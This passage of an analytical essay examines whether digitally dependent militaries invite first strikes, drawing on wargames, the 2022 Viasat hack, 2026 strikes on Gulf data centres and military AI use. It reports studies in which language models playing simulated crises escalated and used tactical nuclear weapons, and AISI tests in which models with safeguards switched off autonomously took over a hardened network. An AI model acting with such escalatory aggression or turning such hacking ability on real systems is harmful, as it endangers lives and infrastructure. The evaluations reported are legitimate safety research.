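For the other half, Healey and Jervis rely on reasoning, expert opinion and historical analogy. They quote Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who calls the incentives to begin a war with a major cyber and space attack "enormous". They compare cyber weapons to the mobilisation timetables of 1914 and to the American bombers based near the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which were threatening but easy to destroy. They also document that the US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. That growth shows how much governments value cyber weapons, but it is weak evidence that governments would use them first.

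*Hacking Nuclear Stability* later provided some support, since use of the cyber weapon by teams without a weakness rose from 45% to 82% as the crisis worsened. But the enemy had already invaded by the second scenario, so players were deciding how to fight a war that had begun. A state that has chosen war may well open it with a cyberattack, as Russia did against the Viasat satellite network in 2022, even if the cyber weapon did not make war more likely. In most of the Naval War College games, players used cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun.

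### What players cannot show

A wargame may not frighten players enough to test a theory about fear, because they lose nothing if they guess wrong. Players might also be bolder than real ministers, because nobody dies. Schneider and colleagues tried to make their crisis absorbing by having teams argue over it for about three hours. In a comparison with a survey version, 97.5% of wargame participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of survey participants, but people can understand a scenario without being frightened by it.

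Each team also made only one move per scenario, with no reply from an opponent. This made the results easy to compare but excluded Schelling's problem, in which each side may strike because it fears that the other, equally afraid, will strike first. The null result for striking early is therefore better evidence of how people react to a known weakness than of how a crisis between two nervous governments would develop. In addition, many players ruled out using nuclear weapons first, but a government might still be willing to pre-empt with conventional missiles.

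American participants struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic asset, and many focused on a port that appeared only in their briefing booklets. Leaders who cared deeply about such a region might have accepted more risk. No one played the weaker state in Schneider's theory, because the two sides differed only in cyber capabilities. When the researchers asked how a stronger or weaker opponent would change their plans, at least 40% of players expected to use cyber operations more.

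### Language models as players

Researchers now also test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in these crises. Schneider co-wrote two early studies, both published in 2024. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

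Newer models also escalate in long games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other or copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's move. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options to make concessions or surrender.

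Models choose nuclear use much less often when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, although nuclear threats were more common. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28% of games, so the number of opportunities does not explain the whole difference, and the format and scenarios must matter as well.

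A tendency to escalate is also different from Schneider's paradox, which concerns escalation caused by dependence on vulnerable systems. The closest result is from Payne's scenario about fear of a first strike, where Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. This was the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately, and a single game cannot show that vulnerability was the cause. Deadlines had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with a deadline resemble Japan's position in 1941, when waiting meant defeat, more than mutual fear.

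Jensen and colleagues varied the country each model advised and the wording of the scenario. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Neither Jensen's team nor Payne varied how much a force depended on its networks.

Researchers could test Schneider's 2019 claim with four versions of one crisis, varying whether a force can fight without its networks and whether the enemy can reach them. If the claim is right, first strikes should be more common only in the version where the force depends on networks the enemy can reach. Models could play each version thousands of times. Many runs would be needed because, in Jensen and colleagues' study, models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. People would also have to play the four versions before researchers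 could conclude much about human leaders.

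## Evidence from networked and AI-enabled forces

Schneider based her 2016 report on real systems that digital technology had made both more capable and easier to attack. Armed forces have since replaced or rebuilt much of that equipment, and attackers have struck satellite links and data centres in two large wars. These wars test the paradox better than a list of design flaws, because in them attackers had to decide when to strike.

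### Schneider's three systems

The SA-3 is a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system from the early 1960s. Crews of the original analogue version needed long training to read its radar, and headquarters could pass them only a few targets. A digital upgrade, the Pechora-2M, gave crews clear displays and accepted targets from other radars. According to advertised figures that Schneider cites, the upgrade raised one missile's chance of destroying its target from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. If each shot is independent, a crew that wants at least a 90% chance of success needs four missiles with the old system. With the upgrade, it needs two if each missile's chance is 0.72 and one if it is 0.99.

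The upgrade also gave enemies new ways into the radar, through the link to headquarters, the display software and computer parts from outside suppliers. Crews who no longer learn how the radar works may not notice when someone feeds it false data. But the digital radar also counters jamming automatically, and Schneider offers no way to compare the weakness this removed with the ones the upgrade added. She mentions an Israeli air raid in 2007 that met no reaction from Syria's air defences, perhaps because of a cyberattack. Any weakness in the Syrian network made the raid easier, but Israel's reason for attacking was to destroy a suspected nuclear reactor.

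Schneider's second example, the US Air Force's Distributed Common Ground System, processes intelligence from aircraft. Before it existed, reconnaissance crews flew home with their film and specialist agencies sent out reports by cable or on paper. By 2015 the system had 12 sites and its analysts reviewed more than 1,200 hours of video a day. If an enemy cut off those sites, aircraft would have to land to deliver their data, and commanders would lose their live picture. Losing this system alone would make the Air Force fight much more slowly, but it could still fight.

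The third example is ALIS, the software that tracked the condition of F-35 fighters and the repairs they needed. It replaced handwritten maintenance logs. A US Navy test team broke into it without being detected, and Schneider warned that a real attack could ground a fleet that kept no manual records.

Several armies still use SA-3s, including upgraded ones that Poland gave to Ukraine. The US Army's testers had called its version of the intelligence network "not survivable", and in 2019 the Army chose commercial software from Palantir to replace part of it. The Air Force kept its network but has been moving it to open software standards and cloud storage. In 2020 the Pentagon announced ODIN, a cloud-based successor to ALIS, but the changeover has run years late. The new software may have fixed specific vulnerabilities, but moving to the cloud does nothing to preserve the ability to work without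 a network.

Potential enemies know about this dependence. Schneider quotes a 2015 Chinese military text, according to which whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace gains "the initiative in war". This is advice on how to fight a war, so it is weaker evidence that American dependence would lead China to start one.

### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented attack of this kind hit KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022. It came about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). The hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely, as TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers* explains. They then sent commands that overwrote key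 data in the memory of customers' modems.

Modems failed between 5 and 9 a.m. Kyiv time. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) lists several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack also affected 5,800 German wind turbines. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022. Russia denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

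Viasat said the modems were "not permanently unusable". But Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) quoted Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, as saying they "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out". Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks. The damage therefore lasted longer than Gartzke's account of cyberattacks suggests, at least for customers with no other connection.

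The Ukrainian army mainly used landlines and kept the satellite as a back-up, as the journalist Kim Zetter explains in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, had spoken of "a really huge loss in communications", which reporters took to mean that the army could not coordinate its units. Zhora corrected this in an interview with Zetter that September.

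Zhora had an obvious reason to play down the damage. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, gives the same explanation but relies on the same interview. Some Ukrainian military users did lose service, according to Air Force Magazine. According to a Carnegie Endowment study, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications, and ordinary jamming gave Russian forces a tactical edge in the battle for Kyiv.

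The network's vulnerability shaped the opening of the war but did not cause it. Russia had spent months massing well over 100,000 troops near the border and would presumably have invaded even if every modem had been secure. The case also reverses the roles in Schneider's theory, since the stronger side attacked the network and the weaker side was the digitally enabled force that could fight on without it. The case fits her 2019 claim, which requires dependence as well as exploitability. But Ukraine's landlines did not deter the attack on the network. Russian planners may have misjudged how much the army needed the satellite, or they may have attacked because they had little to lose.

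Ukraine's forces later became more dependent on satellites because their drone units used SpaceX's Starlink network to transmit video and orders. On 24 July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink was down along the entire front and called for alternatives. Nobody had attacked the network, but in a crisis a government could mistake such a failure for an attack.

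### Data centres in the Gulf war of 2026

The day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 war against Iran, Iranian drones attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026) reports that Amazon has since acknowledged permanently losing some customers' data.

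CNN reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026) that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them by August. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it meant to strike. When it hit the Bahrain site again in July, it cited Amazon's cloud services for American military intelligence as the reason. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are the four companies in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme.

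These attacks did not start the war either. The stronger side struck first, as Schneider's theory predicts, and Iran's missiles were among its targets. But the American and Israeli governments justified the war by citing Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and rulers, and neither said the war was meant to protect its own networks. Iran was also trying to cause economic harm, and it is unclear whether American forces lost any data or computing they needed.

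The strikes are much better evidence about exploitability. Data centres are large warehouses full of expensive equipment, and owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. A military that moves its software from its own bases to a commercial cloud may be better protected from hackers but more vulnerable to missiles.

### How AI changes dependence and centralisation

A force becomes more dependent on AI if it no longer has enough trained staff to work without it. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven, a system that helps staff find and choose targets in images and other data. Probasco reported that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people could not do that work by hand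 if the software failed, but the Army becomes dependent on Maven only if it cuts the other posts or stops training people to fill them.

Military use of AI is also spreading well beyond targeting. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Much of this use is probably for office work, and a unit could still fight if it lost that help for a week, so the number of users is a poor measure of dependence. A better measure would be how much worse units perform in an exercise when the organisers switch the software off.

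How far an AI model centralises a force depends on where it runs. The largest language models need data centres, so every unit that consults one relies on the same few buildings and the links to them. Smaller models can run on the weapons themselves, so they don't depend on a distant data centre that an enemy could attack. Some drones in Ukraine carry software that recognises a target and follows it over the last few hundred metres, even after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

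Grauer ended his review of Schneider's article by asking whether centralised information networks will become more or less vulnerable if AI makes autonomous weapons reliable. The networks should matter less if the weapons can finish their task alone, because an attacker then gains less by destroying the centre, but more if commanders use AI to gather all their data in one place and direct many weapons from there. A single force may do both, with drones that steer themselves but receive their targets from a central system.

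Spreading a model across many weapons also gives them a shared weakness that a map of the network would not show. If 100 drones carry the same model, one trick that fools it may fool all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating any one model. With a single model, the force has a 50% chance of losing all 100 drones. With ten unrelated models on ten drones each, the average loss is still 50 drones, but the chance of losing 90 or more is only about 1%. Using ten models makes an attack less tempting to anyone who needs a decisive result, but the force then has to build, test and update all ten.

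In an article that Grauer reviewed, Michael Horowitz argued that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage first strikes, but that doubts about how one's own weapons and the enemy's would behave could discourage them. A force has fewer doubts about its own weapons as they become more reliable. More reliable autonomy could therefore make a force more confident about attacking first, while also making it less dependent on its networks.

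### How AI changes exploitability

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

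Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the true rate could be somewhat lower than the result suggests.

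The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection on its machines but no active defenders, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models extra starting access by letting them make their traffic appear to come from inside the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Irregular, a security company, had earlier concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

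Zero Energy shows that expert work on a well-built network has become fast and cheap, but it does not establish that AI could break into a monitored military network, let alone disable an air force. The test's goal was to recover one administrator's scrambled password. An attacker who wants to blind an opponent must also know which machines matter and make them fail at the right moment.

Weaker states may soon have similar tools. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' ability. If they do, a state with few hackers could threaten a digitally dependent rival.

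Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, detect intruders and respond faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. Armed forces could easily have many systems that fall behind, because engineers often have to retest a weapon's software before they can change it. However, Schneider warned in 2016 that defences programmed to hack back automatically could act as tripwires and so make the paradox more dangerous.

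AI also changes the timing of attacks, which could either ease or worsen a crisis. Attackers have a reason to use planted code before the defender finds it. If AI can find a new way into the defender's systems within a day, losing an old one matters less and the attacker can wait. But if the defender's AI closes holes just as quickly, every way in is short-lived and the attacker again has a reason to use it early.

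### Remedies and their costs

Schneider's main remedy is to fund the fallback equipment and training that militaries tend to give up. She also recommends war plans that do not depend on digital technology, and accepts that the force would be somewhat less effective while its networks are working.

In the notation of the worked example, back-ups raise S, the value of being struck first. If they raise the digitally dependent force's S from 0 to 0.4, its leaders strike only when they put the chance of attack above 33%, up from 20%. If the lost training also lowers F, the value of striking first, from 0.8 to 0.75, the threshold rises to about 42%. The loss of capability therefore helps to stabilise a crisis, although it would weaken the force in a war. Back-ups do less to restrain an enemy who does not know about them, which is a reason to practise with them openly.

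Training to operate without networks is easier where an older skill does the same job. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, which lets a crew find its position if the ship loses its satellite signal. No older skill can replace live targeting data for a missile. If its network failed, a headquarters that had cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 would need either people in reserve or a plan that requires far fewer targets.

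Dispersing data worked for Ukraine in 2022. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre early in the war, but Ukraine had moved data to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe and kept its services running. This made Ukraine reliant on foreign companies. In the Gulf, Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions, and some who had data only in the damaged sites lost it permanently. Copies protect data in war only if they are too far apart for one attack to reach them all, and each extra copy costs money and gives hackers another target.

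Old technology is the least attractive remedy. Schneider mentioned the floppy disks in the American nuclear command system, but the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage in 2019. Parts for such equipment become scarce, as do technicians who understand it. Much of its protection came from its isolation from other networks. Engineers can isolate new equipment too, if commanders will give up the convenience of a connection.

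In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule may prevent a machine's error from starting a war, but human control does not necessarily make a military less dependent on its networks. An officer who must approve every strike and sees the enemy only through a network depends on it as much as a machine would. Keeping humans in control can even conflict with reducing that dependence. A drone that needs a distant officer's permission to fire stops being useful when its link fails, and letting it choose its own targets would keep it working only by giving up human control.
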